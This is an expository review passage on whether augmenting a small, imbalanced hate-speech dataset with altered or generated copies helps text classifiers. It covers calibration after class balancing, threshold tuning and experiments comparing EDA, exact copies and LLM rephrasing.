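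A third paper, *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019), puts a limit on what the averaging can achieve. Take any quantity that varies from text to text, such as a classifier's loss, and split its variance:

total variance = variance between posts + average variance among versions of one post

Averaging over the versions removes the second part. The first part stays, and only more original posts can reduce its effect. With 229 copies of one post about older people, the team might measure precisely how the loss varies with the wording of that post, but would learn nothing about how hate against older people varies from one author or insult to the next.

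Even this result requires exact invariance: altering every text must leave the overall distribution of texts unchanged. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) states the condition for inputs and labels together. Mirror-image photographs come close to meeting it. EDA doesn't, because it produces sentences people rarely write, such as "My summer neighbour is teaching me to sign this deaf." Identity-term swaps read more naturally, but they can change the correct label when an insult or stereotype works against only one group. The theory also tends to assume reversible changes, and a program cannot restore a deleted word without knowing what it was. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) also starts from reversible changes, though its results can extend to others.

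Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, analyse when an altered copy adds information for a linear model with more features than training examples. The training data are enough to predict the label of any linear combination of the examples, but they contain no information about other directions. A label-preserving change reduces the model's error if it moves an example into one of these other directions, by an amount that depends on how much the direction matters for the true labels. The copy also inherits any mistake in the original's label, so the net effect can be negative. Mixup, which blends two examples and their labels, adds no new directions, so it helps only as regularisation.

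A classifier that only counts words illustrates the distinction. Swapping two words leaves every count unchanged, so for this classifier the altered copy is identical to the original. But if "instructing" appears nowhere else in the training set, replacing "teaching" with it gives the classifier some evidence about a word for which it had none.

That evidence came from whoever compiled the synonym list and from the assumption that this substitution leaves the label unchanged, not from the 80 posts. A rewording by a language model likewise draws on the model's training text. The copy adds outside knowledge if the assumption is true and an error if it is false. A pretrained classifier has already been trained on a great deal of general text and probably treats "teaching" and "instructing" much alike, so the synonym list should help it less than it helps a classifier trained from scratch.

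### Diminishing returns

Even genuine new examples are worth less as they accumulate, because later ones resemble earlier ones. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, turned this into a formula. They imagine that a class has room for N distinct prototypes. Each new example either falls entirely within what earlier examples have covered or adds one full unit. If the first n − 1 examples have covered E_{n−1} units, the next one is redundant with probability E_{n−1}/N, so on average

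E_n = 1 + β E_{n−1}, with β = (N − 1)/N.

Starting from E₁ = 1, this adds up to

E_n = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β).

With N = 200, the team's 80 hateful posts count as about 66, and its 920 harmless posts as about 198. Reading and labelling another 920 harmless posts would bring their total to 1,840 but raise their effective number only to about 200.

The formula assumes that every example is a fresh random draw from the class, so applying it to the 80 originals plus the 840 copies would wrongly give the hateful class 198 as well. Cui and colleagues, who worked on images, treat all altered versions of a picture as the same example. By that rule, the balanced hateful class still counts as 66, and the 230 versions of one post still count as 1.

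They use the effective number to set less extreme class weights. Each hateful post then gets 3 times the weight of a harmless one, compared with 11.5 times when balancing by raw counts.

The model is an idealisation, and its answer depends heavily on N. If N is 2,000, the 80 posts count as 78 and the 920 as about 738, and the weight rises from 3 to 9.4. Nobody can simply count the prototypes of hateful speech, and Cui and colleagues, for lack of better information, use a single N for every class in a dataset. The model also rules out partial overlap, which is a serious omission here because a good paraphrase partly repeats the old example and partly adds something new.

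### What balancing does to the scores

Most classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, which people often read as the probability that a post is hateful. This reading is valid only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the posts it scores at 0.9 are hateful, and balancing the training data breaks that calibration.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a post is hateful are the product of two things: how much more typical its text is of hateful posts than of harmless ones, and the odds of hate before anyone reads it. On a training set that is half hateful, the prior odds are 1 to 1. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, all of which must come from the text. Where 8% of posts are hateful, the prior odds are 0.08/0.92, or about 0.087. The true odds are then 9 × 0.087 = 0.78, which is a probability of 0.78/1.78, or about 0.44. In general,

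true odds = score odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π_train/(1 − π_train)],

where π is the share of hateful posts where the classifier is at work and π_train is their share in training. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent rule. The table applies it to the team's data and to ordinary traffic with 0.29% hateful posts.

| Score after training at 50/50 | Probability of hate if 8% of posts are hateful | Probability of hate if 0.29% are hateful |
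|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The correction takes almost no computation and never changes the order in which the classifier ranks posts. It is valid only if balancing changed the proportions of the classes but not the mix of texts within each class. Exact copies meet this condition on average if the program copies every post equally often, but altered copies don't, because they add wordings to the hateful class that real users may never write.

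Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested a closely related case on five tables of numerical data, using SMOTE, which creates new examples of the rare class at points between existing ones. Scores missed the observed frequencies by an average of 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Fitting a new scale to labelled examples kept out of training reduced the gap to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that the synthetic examples distort the rare class itself. The moderation team could refit its scale in the same way, but to match real traffic it would need labelled posts from real traffic, where a random thousand would contain about three hateful ones.

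### Weights and thresholds as alternatives

Copying examples exactly is equivalent to weighting them, so a team that wants more emphasis on hateful posts can set class weights instead. The scores should shift the same way as with copying, because the classifier minimises the same loss. In Liu's experiments the shift was small with either method. The average gap between scores and frequencies was 0.052 with no balancing, 0.058 with class weights and 0.064 with exact copies. Discarding examples of the common class raised it to 0.186.

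An even simpler option is to train on the data as it is and move the threshold, the score above which the team flags a post. A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced classifier corresponds to 0.08 on a calibrated, unbalanced one. Balancing therefore amounts to flagging any post with at least an 8% chance of being hateful, which makes sense if missing a hateful post is 11.5 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. A team may hold that view, but few people who balance a dataset state it. Elkan recommends training on the data as given and then choosing the threshold explicitly, based on how bad each kind of error is.

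Medical researchers have most thoroughly tested whether lowering the decision threshold can replace balancing the data. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, predicted ovarian cancer in a group where about 20% of patients had it. With no balancing and a threshold of 0.5, their models found only about 30% of the cancers. Balancing raised this to around 70%, but so did keeping the original data and lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of patients in the training set who had cancer. The models ranked patients equally well either way, but only those trained on balanced data greatly overstated the risk.

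Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and found that no form of balancing systematically improved how well the models ranked patients. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, found that after exact copying, correcting for the changed class proportions generally restored calibration without affecting the ranking. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, found in their own comparison that tuning the decision threshold without balancing beat SMOTE on the geometric mean of the two classes' recall. They also cite work in which balancing helped weaker classifiers.

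All of these studies used tables of measurements, in which a strong classifier can often rank cases well without copies or weights. Moving the threshold cannot fix a bad ranking, and no theorem guarantees that a neural network will learn a good one from 80 hateful posts. About a quarter of random batches of 16 posts from the team's data would contain no hateful post, so the network might learn too little about hate for any threshold to help. In that case, copies or weights might improve the ranking. However, Intharah and colleagues report that image-recognition networks learned features at least as well from unbalanced data and needed balancing only for the final decision rule.

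Altered copies could teach the classifier that certain changes of wording don't matter, which neither weights nor thresholds can do. How much this helps depends on how many of the copies still fit their original labels, and on whether the classifier already treated the wordings as equivalent. The formulas assume that the labels still fit, and they have no term for what the classifier had already learned.

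## Experiments on general text classification

Most experiments on text augmentation use ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, which topic a news item covers, or what kind of answer a question calls for. These tasks have thousands of labelled texts, so a researcher can simulate a shortage by training on only 20 examples, then add back some of the others to measure how much real new data would have helped. Changing one word is also less likely to make a label wrong than in hate speech, since a positive review usually stays positive. If altered copies don't improve classification more than exact copies under these conditions, we would need a special reason to expect them to do so on hateful posts.

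### EDA and the older networks

Wei and Zou tested EDA on five classification tasks: film reviews, customer reviews, pro and con statements, question types, and subjective versus objective sentences. They used two kinds of neural network common before BERT. A convolutional network looks for short patterns of words, and a recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time. Both had to learn from the training set how words combine into sentences.

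EDA raised average accuracy by 3.0 points with 500 training examples (from 76.9% to 79.9%) and by 0.8 points with the full training sets (from 87.8% to 88.6%). Models trained with EDA on half of the data were as accurate as models trained without it on all of the data.

Each of the four edits helped at low rates. Random deletion gave the largest gains when it removed few words, but severely hurt performance when it removed up to half of them. Synonym replacement also hurt performance at high rates. Random insertion was fairly safe at every rate, probably because it keeps all the original words in order.

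Wei and Zou did not train on exact copies for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 3.0 points came from the changed words and how much from showing the networks more text per pass. With the 16 copies per original that they recommend for sets this small, each pass is 17 times as long.

Random edits can also lower accuracy. Wang (2022), in *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always*, tested a revised version of EDA on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, a task in which edits more easily change the correct label. With 10,000 English question pairs, the edits lowered average accuracy from 65.4% to 63.4%. They began to help at 150,000 pairs, and even with all 260,000 the gain was only 0.7 points. In Chinese, they began to help at about 50,000 pairs. EDA had shown the opposite pattern, with the smallest datasets gaining the most.

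Wang suspects that the edits turned some matching questions into non-matching ones, and that a small training set has too few clean examples to make up for the wrong labels. Every network trained for three passes over its data, so the augmented runs had more training and still did worse. Hateful posts are probably more like question pairs than film reviews in how easily an edit can make their labels wrong.

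Wei and Zou expected EDA to do little for pretrained models. They cited an experiment in which it made almost no difference to ULMFiT, an early pretrained model, and predicted the same for BERT. A year later, in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (2020), Longpre, Wang and DuBois tested common augmentation methods on pretrained models, using fewer than 10,000 training examples. The methods did not consistently help, and the evidence suggested that the amount of pretraining was the main reason.

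### The Copy experiment

Papers nevertheless kept reporting gains from augmentation for BERT, especially with very small training sets. In *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024) suspected that the unaugmented classifiers in those papers had been trained too briefly.

The suspicion comes from how researchers decide when to stop training. A common rule ends training once the score on a separate set of labelled texts, the validation set, has not improved for a fixed number of passes through the training data, called the patience. Suppose the program updates the classifier after every eight texts. Ten examples then give two updates per pass, so with a patience of five, training may stop after ten updates without improvement. If ten altered copies of each example are added, a pass has 14 updates and the same rule allows 70. The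 augmented classifier can therefore train for seven times as many updates without improvement before the rule stops it, whatever the copies contain.

Piedboeuf and Langlais first tuned the classifier without augmentation. They stopped training only after 50 passes without improvement, searched for the best learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and tried label smoothing, which trains the classifier towards slightly less than full certainty. They then reran the unaugmented baselines of earlier studies. One published score rose from 79.4 to 91.6 for questions sorted by type, and another from 48.6 to 66.8 for commands to a voice assistant. Their own earlier baselines rose less, by between 0 and 3.5 points. They note that better tuning often raised scores by more than the original papers had claimed for augmentation.

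The main experiment used BERT on five datasets: film reviews, question types, voice commands, and two versions of a set of ironic tweets, one with two labels and one with four. The training sets started with about 10 or 20 examples, spread equally over the labels. Each original then got ten added texts according to the description of the method, but one according to the caption of the results. A second series used 500 and 1,000 examples, with one added text per original. Every run was repeated 15 times.

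This study is unusually informative because it includes a "Copy" condition, which adds exact copies of texts, and a "Perfect" condition, which adds real, held-out labelled examples. The scores below are averages over the five datasets, using accuracy for tasks with two labels and macro-F1 for the others.

| Added texts | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
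| None | 51.1 | 56.6 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| Exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| EDA | 50.9 | 57.8 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Back-translation | 48.8 | 57.4 | 75.1 | 77.3 |
| Rephrasing by GPT-3.5 | 51.7 | 55.9 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| Generated by GPT-3.5 from three examples | 60.7 | 61.5 | 74.5 | 77.0 |
| Extra real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 | 77.2 | 79.1 |

No method that altered existing texts did clearly better than copying them exactly, and neither approach did much better than no augmentation. Across the ten comparisons at the two smallest training set sizes, EDA beat exact copies by a statistically significant margin twice and never lost to them. Rephrasing by GPT-3.5 beat them once and lost three times. Gaps of a point or less between the averages are therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Adding real examples gained 14 or 15 points at the small sizes and still helped at 1,000.

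Piedboeuf and Langlais conclude from this that altered copies help mostly by adding training time. The Copy condition tests this idea well because copying every example equally often in a balanced dataset leaves the examples' relative weights unchanged and only adds updates. Those extra updates don't help a classifier that has already trained long enough.

They then dropped the assumption that a team has a large validation set to tune on, and the copies began to help. In one version there was no validation set, and BERT trained on the small sets for a random number of passes between 50 and 150. The average score was 47.9 without augmentation, 49.1 with EDA and 49.6 with exact copies. In another version they added the validation data to the training set, which gave them several hundred examples or more, and trained for four to eight passes. The scores were then 75.8, 77.8 and 78.6 respectively.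 Augmentation may well help a team that can't tune carefully, but copying the originals would help at least as much.

This also explains how so many papers could report gains in good faith. If they compared EDA with an undertrained baseline, EDA did score higher.

#### Where generated examples helped and where they hurt

Generated examples were the exception in the table. At 10 examples, the average over reviews, question types and voice commands rose from 58.4 to 77.8 when GPT-3.5 wrote new texts from three samples. Real data raised it to 82.9, but on film reviews alone, the generated texts scored higher than the real ones, 87.7 against 82.3.

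On both irony datasets, the generated texts lowered the score at both sizes. Noise explains part of this, since even real examples lowered the score in two of these four cases, but the generated texts were also poor. When asked for tweets without irony, GPT-3.5 wrote one that began "Wow, I absolutely love it when my phone battery dies". Rephrasing could also remove the irony from a tweet that was still labelled ironic. One such tweet said that work should be fun today and ended with an unamused face, and GPT-3.5 turned it into a flat statement that work would be unenjoyable.

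By 500 examples the generated texts no longer helped on average. The classifier had apparently learned by then what they could teach it.

The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They tested only BERT, on short English texts in balanced datasets. They write that augmentation might still be useful for unbalanced data, which is what the moderation team has. They also did not vary patience, learning rate and label smoothing one at a time, so training time is their best explanation of the pattern, but they have not isolated it as the cause. Still, anyone who attributes a gain to altered words now has to show that exact copies do worse.

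### Rephrasing against cheap word insertion

In a second large study, *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) tested which kind of altered copy is worth paying for. They trained classifiers 267,300 times on six English datasets of news topics, requests to digital assistants, and sentiment, using 5 to 100 originals per label and 1 to 15 copies per original. The classifiers were BERT, a smaller version of it called DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but more thorough pretraining.

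GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 rephrased sentences, inserted words and swapped words. The cheaper methods were back-translation, replacing masked words with BERT, and inserting new words with BERT. The experiments then compared the best method of each kind, which were rephrasing with a language model and inserting words with BERT.

Most comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. In the rest, the results depended on the classifier. When the researchers trained all of a classifier's parameters, rephrasing won 101 to 8 with BERT and 90 to 10 with DistilBERT, but only 51 to 25 with RoBERTa. They also tried QLoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small add-on to a compressed model. With RoBERTa trained that way, word insertion won 72 to 49, largely because of one news dataset. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the three classifiers about 80% of the time, so a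 team that picks the best classifier has the least to gain from expensive rephrased copies.

The results also depended on the number of originals. With 5 to 20 per label, rephrasing gave up to 11% better accuracy than word insertion in the cases where it was ahead, or up to 17% with QLoRA. With 30 or more, its advantage was at most 4%, or 6% with QLoRA, and word insertion was ahead more often.

| | Word insertion with BERT | Rephrasing by a language model |
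|---|---|---|
| Money | about $0.30 | about $5 |
| Time | 40 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Emissions | 0.047 kg CO₂ | 0.13 kg CO₂ |
| Copies with a valid label, in a manual check | 95–97% | 100% |

The costs are for 15 copies of each of 100 originals per label. Cegin and colleagues judge the extra expense worthwhile only when originals are very scarce. For a single small dataset, five dollars is little reason to choose either way. The moderation team would pay far more to have someone read a sample of its copies, so the share of valid labels matters more to it than the price. That share was measured on news, requests and reviews, so it is weak evidence of how many hateful posts would still be hateful after rephrasing.

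The study had no exact-copy condition, so it ranks two ways of altering texts without testing whether either one beats repetition. For each method, the researchers also used whichever number of copies gave the most accurate classifier. This makes both methods look better than they would in practice, where a team has to choose the number before it knows the result. As in nearly all work of this kind, the models may also have already seen the data. The datasets are public, and Cegin and colleagues say they don't know whether GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 had trained on them. If so, the models may have learned more about what a typical example looks like than they would have for a new collection of posts.

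### Using the copies without their labels

The best case for augmenting pretrained models comes from using the copies for continued pretraining, which Shi and Lipani (2023) tested in *Rethink the Effectiveness of Text Data Augmentation*. They gave RoBERTa 16 examples per class on each of seven tasks and made two back-translated copies of each example, one through German and one through Russian. In one arm they added the copies to the labelled training set as usual. In the other they continued pretraining by training the model to predict hidden words in the copies before it learned the task. They trained the classifier in three ways on each task, which gave 21 cases.

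The copies helped in 11 of the 21 cases when used as labelled examples, about what chance would produce, and in 18 when used for continued pretraining. The average score was 74.9 without augmentation, 75.5 with labelled copies and 77.0 with continued pretraining. The largest gain, from 65.1% to 75.3%, came on a dataset of positive and negative opinions, where the baseline varied by more than 12 points from run to run.

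A plausible reason for the difference is that continued pretraining, in its simplest form, doesn't use labels, so an altered copy that no longer fits its label does little harm. A post whose slur has been replaced with a mild word is still roughly the right kind of online text. A moderation team could also continue pretraining on the many posts it has collected but never labelled, without making altered copies.

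Shi and Lipani did not run continued pretraining on the 16 originals per class alone, so the gain may come from the additional training, with the rewording contributing little. The Copy condition settled this question for labelled examples, but it is still open for continued pretraining. Their result is consistent with the Copy experiment, since labelled copies did almost nothing in either.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

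Newer studies mostly examine generated examples and confirm that they can replace human-labelled ones only up to a point. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3 70B to write training texts for sentiment, topic and intent classification in 11 languages, from Welsh and Telugu to English. They trained a smaller multilingual classifier on either these texts or the same number of human-labelled ones, repeating each run 20 times. The two kinds of data worked equally well up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, adding human-labelled texts kept improving the classifier, while adding generated ones helped little. With 400 examples, the gap reached 10 points in languages with few or moderate resources and 5 points in English and German.

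Pecher and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the generated texts, and say they made no special effort to increase it. On English sarcasm, adding more text of either kind did not clearly improve results, and human examples still gave scores up to 4 points higher.

In *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification* (2026), language models generated English and Urdu training data for a task about how sentences relate to each other. When the datasets were the same size, classifiers learned less from generated examples than from human ones. Larger generated sets raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, but they also meant more training updates, so the experiment could not separate the effect of more text from that of more training. The paper acknowledges this problem, which also affected the Copy experiment two years earlier.

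*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) reports a contrary result. It used six open language models to write training texts for sorting patents under 64 labels. With a fixed budget, a mixture of about 20–30% real and 70–80% generated text beat both all-real and all-generated data. This may be because patents use a stiff and predictable style that a language model can imitate well. Social media posts are harder to imitate, as the irony tweets showed.

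Generating the text with a stronger language model does not guarantee a better classifier either. In *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, to write labelled sentences in Fongbe, a language of Benin. Training on these sentences lowered the score for recognising names by 1.8 points and raised accuracy on parts of speech by 0.3. Both tasks require a label for every word, so the model has many more chances to make a mistake than when it gives each post a single label.

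Augmentation can still help better classifiers. In *ToxiGAN*'s (2026) experiment on toxic comments, adding generated texts raised macro-F1 by 1.2 points for ModernBERT and 1.6 points for DeBERTa-v3, two newer pretrained models, compared with no augmentation.

GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 wrote most of the texts in the experiments described so far, and today's best models write much better. Using them could well improve generated examples, which suffered from stock phrasing and misread instructions. They are less likely to make rephrasing ordinary sentences worthwhile, because the rephrased copies were mostly fine and the pretrained classifier already handled the different wording.

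#### A gain that is too good

Some recent papers still report large gains from simple methods. Mayaleh and Mayaleh (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning*, sampled 5,000 film reviews and made one altered copy of each. BERT's accuracy rose from 89% to 97%. A random forest, an older method that combines the votes of many decision trees, went from 83% to 98%.

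The random forest also reached 98% with back-translated copies, which were almost identical to the originals (average cosine similarity 0.9999). Such close copies are unlikely to add enough new language to explain a 15-point gain. The test results cover 1,000 reviews for BERT and 2,000 for the random forest, or 10% and 20% of the enlarged set of 10,000. This suggests that the researchers split the data after adding the copies, so that copies of training reviews ended up in the test set. Mayaleh and Mayaleh write that they augmented only the training data, but that is hard to reconcile with the size of the test sets. The experiment is best left out of the count until someone repeats it.

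### When the classes are unequal

The Copy experiment used balanced classes, whereas most people augment hate-speech data because its classes are imbalanced. Two studies of emotion in text come closer to this situation. Both use GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions, some of which are very rare.

Inoshita compared 11 methods on seven datasets, with 5,000 training texts in each and an average of one added text per original. The classifier was DistilBERT, and each score is the macro-F1 averaged over five runs. One task has 28 labels, including neutral, and its largest class has over 500 times as many examples as its smallest.

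| Added texts | Film reviews, 2 labels | News, 4 labels | Emotions, 13 labels | Emotions, 28 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.910 | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| EDA | 0.877 | 0.910 | 0.590 | 0.277 |
| AEDA (punctuation only) | 0.871 | 0.911 | 0.596 | 0.284 |
| Back-translation | 0.876 | 0.913 | 0.595 | 0.277 |
| Real training texts, reused | 0.872 | 0.911 | 0.597 | 0.292 |
| Rephrasing by Llama 3.1 | 0.879 | 0.909 | 0.557 | 0.237 |

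The choice of method made no practical difference on the nearly balanced tasks, in line with Piedboeuf and Langlais, but every method in the table helped a great deal on the unbalanced ones. At first sight this seems the best evidence for augmentation in the literature on general text.

AEDA and the reuse of real texts add no new words, yet they matched or beat back-translation and EDA, and both clearly beat the language model. New wording therefore can't have been the main thing that helped the classifier.

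The gains from augmentation may come from more training. All runs lasted three passes with 32 texts per update, so the classifier got about 470 updates on the original data and about 940 on the enlarged sets. Inoshita did not give the unaugmented classifier six passes to match, and it may well have been undertrained on the emotions. The gains may also come from giving rare labels more weight, at least for the method that reuses real texts, which draws them from the small classes. Inoshita suggests instead that the best methods keep each class's texts close to the real ones. This fits the ranking among the augmented sets, which all had about the same number of updates, with the language model's texts trailing.

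Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, included exact copies as a baseline and added texts only for the five rarest emotions, which had between 75 and 291 examples each. Threefold copying raised the macro-F1 on those five from 0.211 to 0.330 for LaBSE, a pretrained multilingual model, and from 0.174 to 0.229 for DistilBERT. Scores on the other emotions fell slightly with LaBSE and rose slightly with DistilBERT, so the improvement over all labels was only 0.010 and 0.016, respectively. Radliński and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that rephrasing and back-translation did as well as or better than generating new examples.

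Plain repetition can therefore help a rare class a good deal, which the balanced experiments could not show, but it needs enough examples to repeat. Inoshita's 5,000 training texts contained as few as three examples of the rarest emotions. On six of these emotions, including grief, pride and relief, the classifier scored an F1 of zero in every run with EDA, AEDA, back-translation and reused texts. Two methods that generated new texts occasionally scored above zero, between 0.07 and 0.33. Radliński and colleagues chose five of these six emotions, and simple copying worked when they had at least 75 real examples of each. The moderation team has about as few examples as Inoshita did, with four posts about deaf people and one about older people.

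## Measurements of repetition and outdated data

All 229 copies that the team would make for older people come from one post. Evans and colleagues warned that too much augmentation leaves a dataset stale, which could mean two things here. The copies may repeat what the classifier has already learned from the post, or they may carry forward the vocabulary and news of the year it was written. Researchers measure repetition by comparing copies with their originals and with one another. They measure how fast a dataset goes out of date by training a detector on older posts and testing it on newer ones.

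### Counting duplicates, words and distances

The simplest measure of repetition is the share of duplicates. Cegin and colleagues compared language models with cheaper methods on news, requests and reviews, and found that about 80% of the back-translated texts were duplicates. They had asked for up to 15 copies of each original and kept two or three different ones. They suspect that the duplicates came from translating only through German and from the limits of the translation model. Of the back-translations they checked by hand, 98% to 99% still fitted their label, as expected of texts that come back almost unchanged. Inserting or replacing words with BERT produced at most 0.5% duplicates, and rephrasing with a language model produced none.

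At that rate, the moderation team would ask for 840 back-translations and get about 170 different texts. But a duplicate count includes only exact matches, so a copy with one changed word counts as new.

Amadeus and Cruz Castañeda (2024), in *Evaluation Metrics for Text Data Augmentation in NLP*, collected finer measures. One of them, novelty, compares the words of a copy S with those of every text C in the original dataset:

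novelty(S) = 1 − max J(S, C), where J = (words in both texts) / (words in either text).

The table shows this measure for copies of "My deaf neighbour is teaching me to sign this summer", along with the number of three-word sequences in each copy that are not in the original.

| Copy | Novelty | New three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym: "instructing" for "teaching" | 0.18 | 3 of 8 |
| Swap: "summer" and "deaf" trade places | 0 | 3 of 8 |
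| Deletion: without "deaf" | 0.10 | 1 of 7 |
| Back-translation: "teaching me sign language" | 0.18 | 4 of 8 |
| Rephrasing: "This summer I'm learning sign language from my neighbour, who is deaf." | 0.53 | 10 of 10 |

Deletion scores higher on novelty than a swap, even though it adds no new words, because a missing word also makes two texts differ. The swap turns the sentence into nonsense but scores as well on new sequences as replacing a word with a synonym.

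Other measures describe a whole set of texts. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and the unique-trigram ratio does the same for three-word sequences. Self-BLEU compares each text with the others in the set, and a high value means they share many word sequences. The ratios are only comparable between sets of similar size, because common words recur as a set grows. A post of ten different words has a type-token ratio of 1, and 230 exact copies of it have a ratio of 0.004.

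A good paraphrase shares few words with its original, so word counts can't distinguish it from a new idea. Distances between embeddings do this better, because the paraphrase should still lie close to its original. To find unusual texts, researchers average the embeddings of all texts with the same label and look for the texts furthest from that average.

None of these measures detects wrong labels, and nonsensical texts like those that passed Casula and Tonelli's filter can be very varied.

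### How many copies, and how much change

Wei and Zou tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 EDA copies per original and changed between 5% and 50% of the words. They recommend these settings:

| Training examples | Copies per original | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 5% |
| 5,000 or more | 4 | 10% |

Small training sets gained a lot from many altered copies of each original, but on larger sets, more than four copies per original did not help. Changing about 10% of the words worked best overall, and heavy editing hurt performance. Random swaps, for instance, helped when they affected up to 20% of the words but helped less from 30%, where they come close to shuffling the sentence.

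Repetition is most likely when a program makes many copies of each post and changes few words in each copy. Random deletion at a rate of 5% per word leaves about 60% of ten-word posts unchanged, so if a program uses it for a quarter of its copies, about 15% of the copies of these posts will be identical to the originals.

By this table, the team's 1,000 posts would need 8 to 16 copies each, close to the ten or eleven it plans for its hateful posts. But Wei and Zou used networks without pretraining, which had more to learn from each copy. Cegin and colleagues found that RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with all parameters trained, usually reached their best accuracy with fewer than five copies per original, even though there were at most 100 originals per label. The more originals there were, the fewer copies the models needed. Models trained with QLoRA, a less resource-intensive method, benefited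 from more copies. The curve for back-translation means little beyond three copies, because the method produced hardly any more distinct ones.

Cegin and colleagues also added back-translations to the texts with inserted words, but the mixture compared less favorably with rephrasing than the inserted words alone did. They suggest that too many copies may make the training set less like the texts the classifier will be used on.

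### Variety and correct labels

If close copies teach little, the obvious remedy is to ask for more varied ones. Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, tested three ways of doing this, all borrowed from projects that pay people to write paraphrases. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, first reworded a few originals per label with a plain instruction. In a second round the researchers added one of these:

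- *Forbidden words.* The model must avoid the three words that best identify the label in the first round's texts.
- *Hints.* The model sees three unusual earlier rewordings of the same original, chosen by embedding distance.
- *Chaining.* The model rewords the unusual rewordings instead of the originals.

Forbidding words gave the most varied texts. These texts had more distinct words than plain rewordings in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, and more distinct three-word sequences in 29. The increase was only 2% to 10% and was not statistically significant. Classifiers trained on the texts did not improve reliably. Mistral, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, did significantly better in nine of the 30 combinations and worse in two, while BERT did better in one and worse in three.

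Hints added little variety but produced the best classifiers. Mistral's accuracy rose significantly in 14 of the 30 combinations and never fell significantly, with relative gains between 1% and 11%. BERT's gains were at most 2.5%, and no more than three of them were significant. Results also varied less from run to run. Chaining made little difference, and combining hints with forbidden words worked less well than using either alone.

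More varied wording therefore did not produce a better classifier. Wrong labels do not explain this, because the researchers checked half of the rewordings by hand and found that all had kept their meaning. They suspect that some forbidden words were unrelated to the sentence being reworded.

Forbidding words would probably do more damage with hateful posts, because the words that best identify the hateful label are likely to be slurs and names of groups. A model that must avoid them will tend to write something milder or vaguer, but the copy will keep the label "hateful". Showing the model unusual but correctly labelled rewordings seems safer. Someone would still have to read them first, since a rewording may be furthest from the average because it is no longer hateful.

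### Repeated and rephrased text in language-model training

Developers of large language models face a similar choice on a much larger scale. The supply of good human-written text no longer keeps pace with their computing power, so they can train on the same text several times or have a model rephrase it. According to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), Muennighoff and co-workers found by 2023 that extra passes over a fixed body of text bring diminishing returns.

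Since then, researchers have compared repetition with rewriting. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measures "effective tokens", the amount of fresh text needed to train an equally good model. Its rewriting method yielded 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition and 3.0 times as many as an earlier method of rephrasing web pages. Once the gains from repetition levelled off, further repetition soon made the models worse.

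Rephrasing can mean turning a web page into encyclopedia-like prose or into questions and answers, the two forms that *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examines. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* summarises a 2025 experiment with over a thousand models, in which the best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text, and rephrased text alone gave worse results than natural text. Rephrased text may also contain repetition that is harder to count, because the repetition comes from one model's tendencies and a handful of prompts. *BeyondWeb* (2025) identifies the lack of a measure for this repetition as an open problem.

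Rewording can clearly beat repetition, which seems to contradict Piedboeuf and Langlais's experiment, where exact copies worked as well as altered ones. The results probably differ because BERT has already largely learned which wordings mean the same thing, while a new language model has not, and because a new model's training text has no labels that rewording could spoil.

### Detectors trained on older posts

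A detector can get worse over time even if its training set stays the same. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured this on 256,173 reader comments that a large German newspaper received between November 2018 and June 2020. Its moderators had rejected about 6.5% of them. The researchers built two training sets of equal size, one with comments from before the test period and one with comments from the whole 20 months. They tested both classifiers on comments from November 2019 onwards that neither had trained on.

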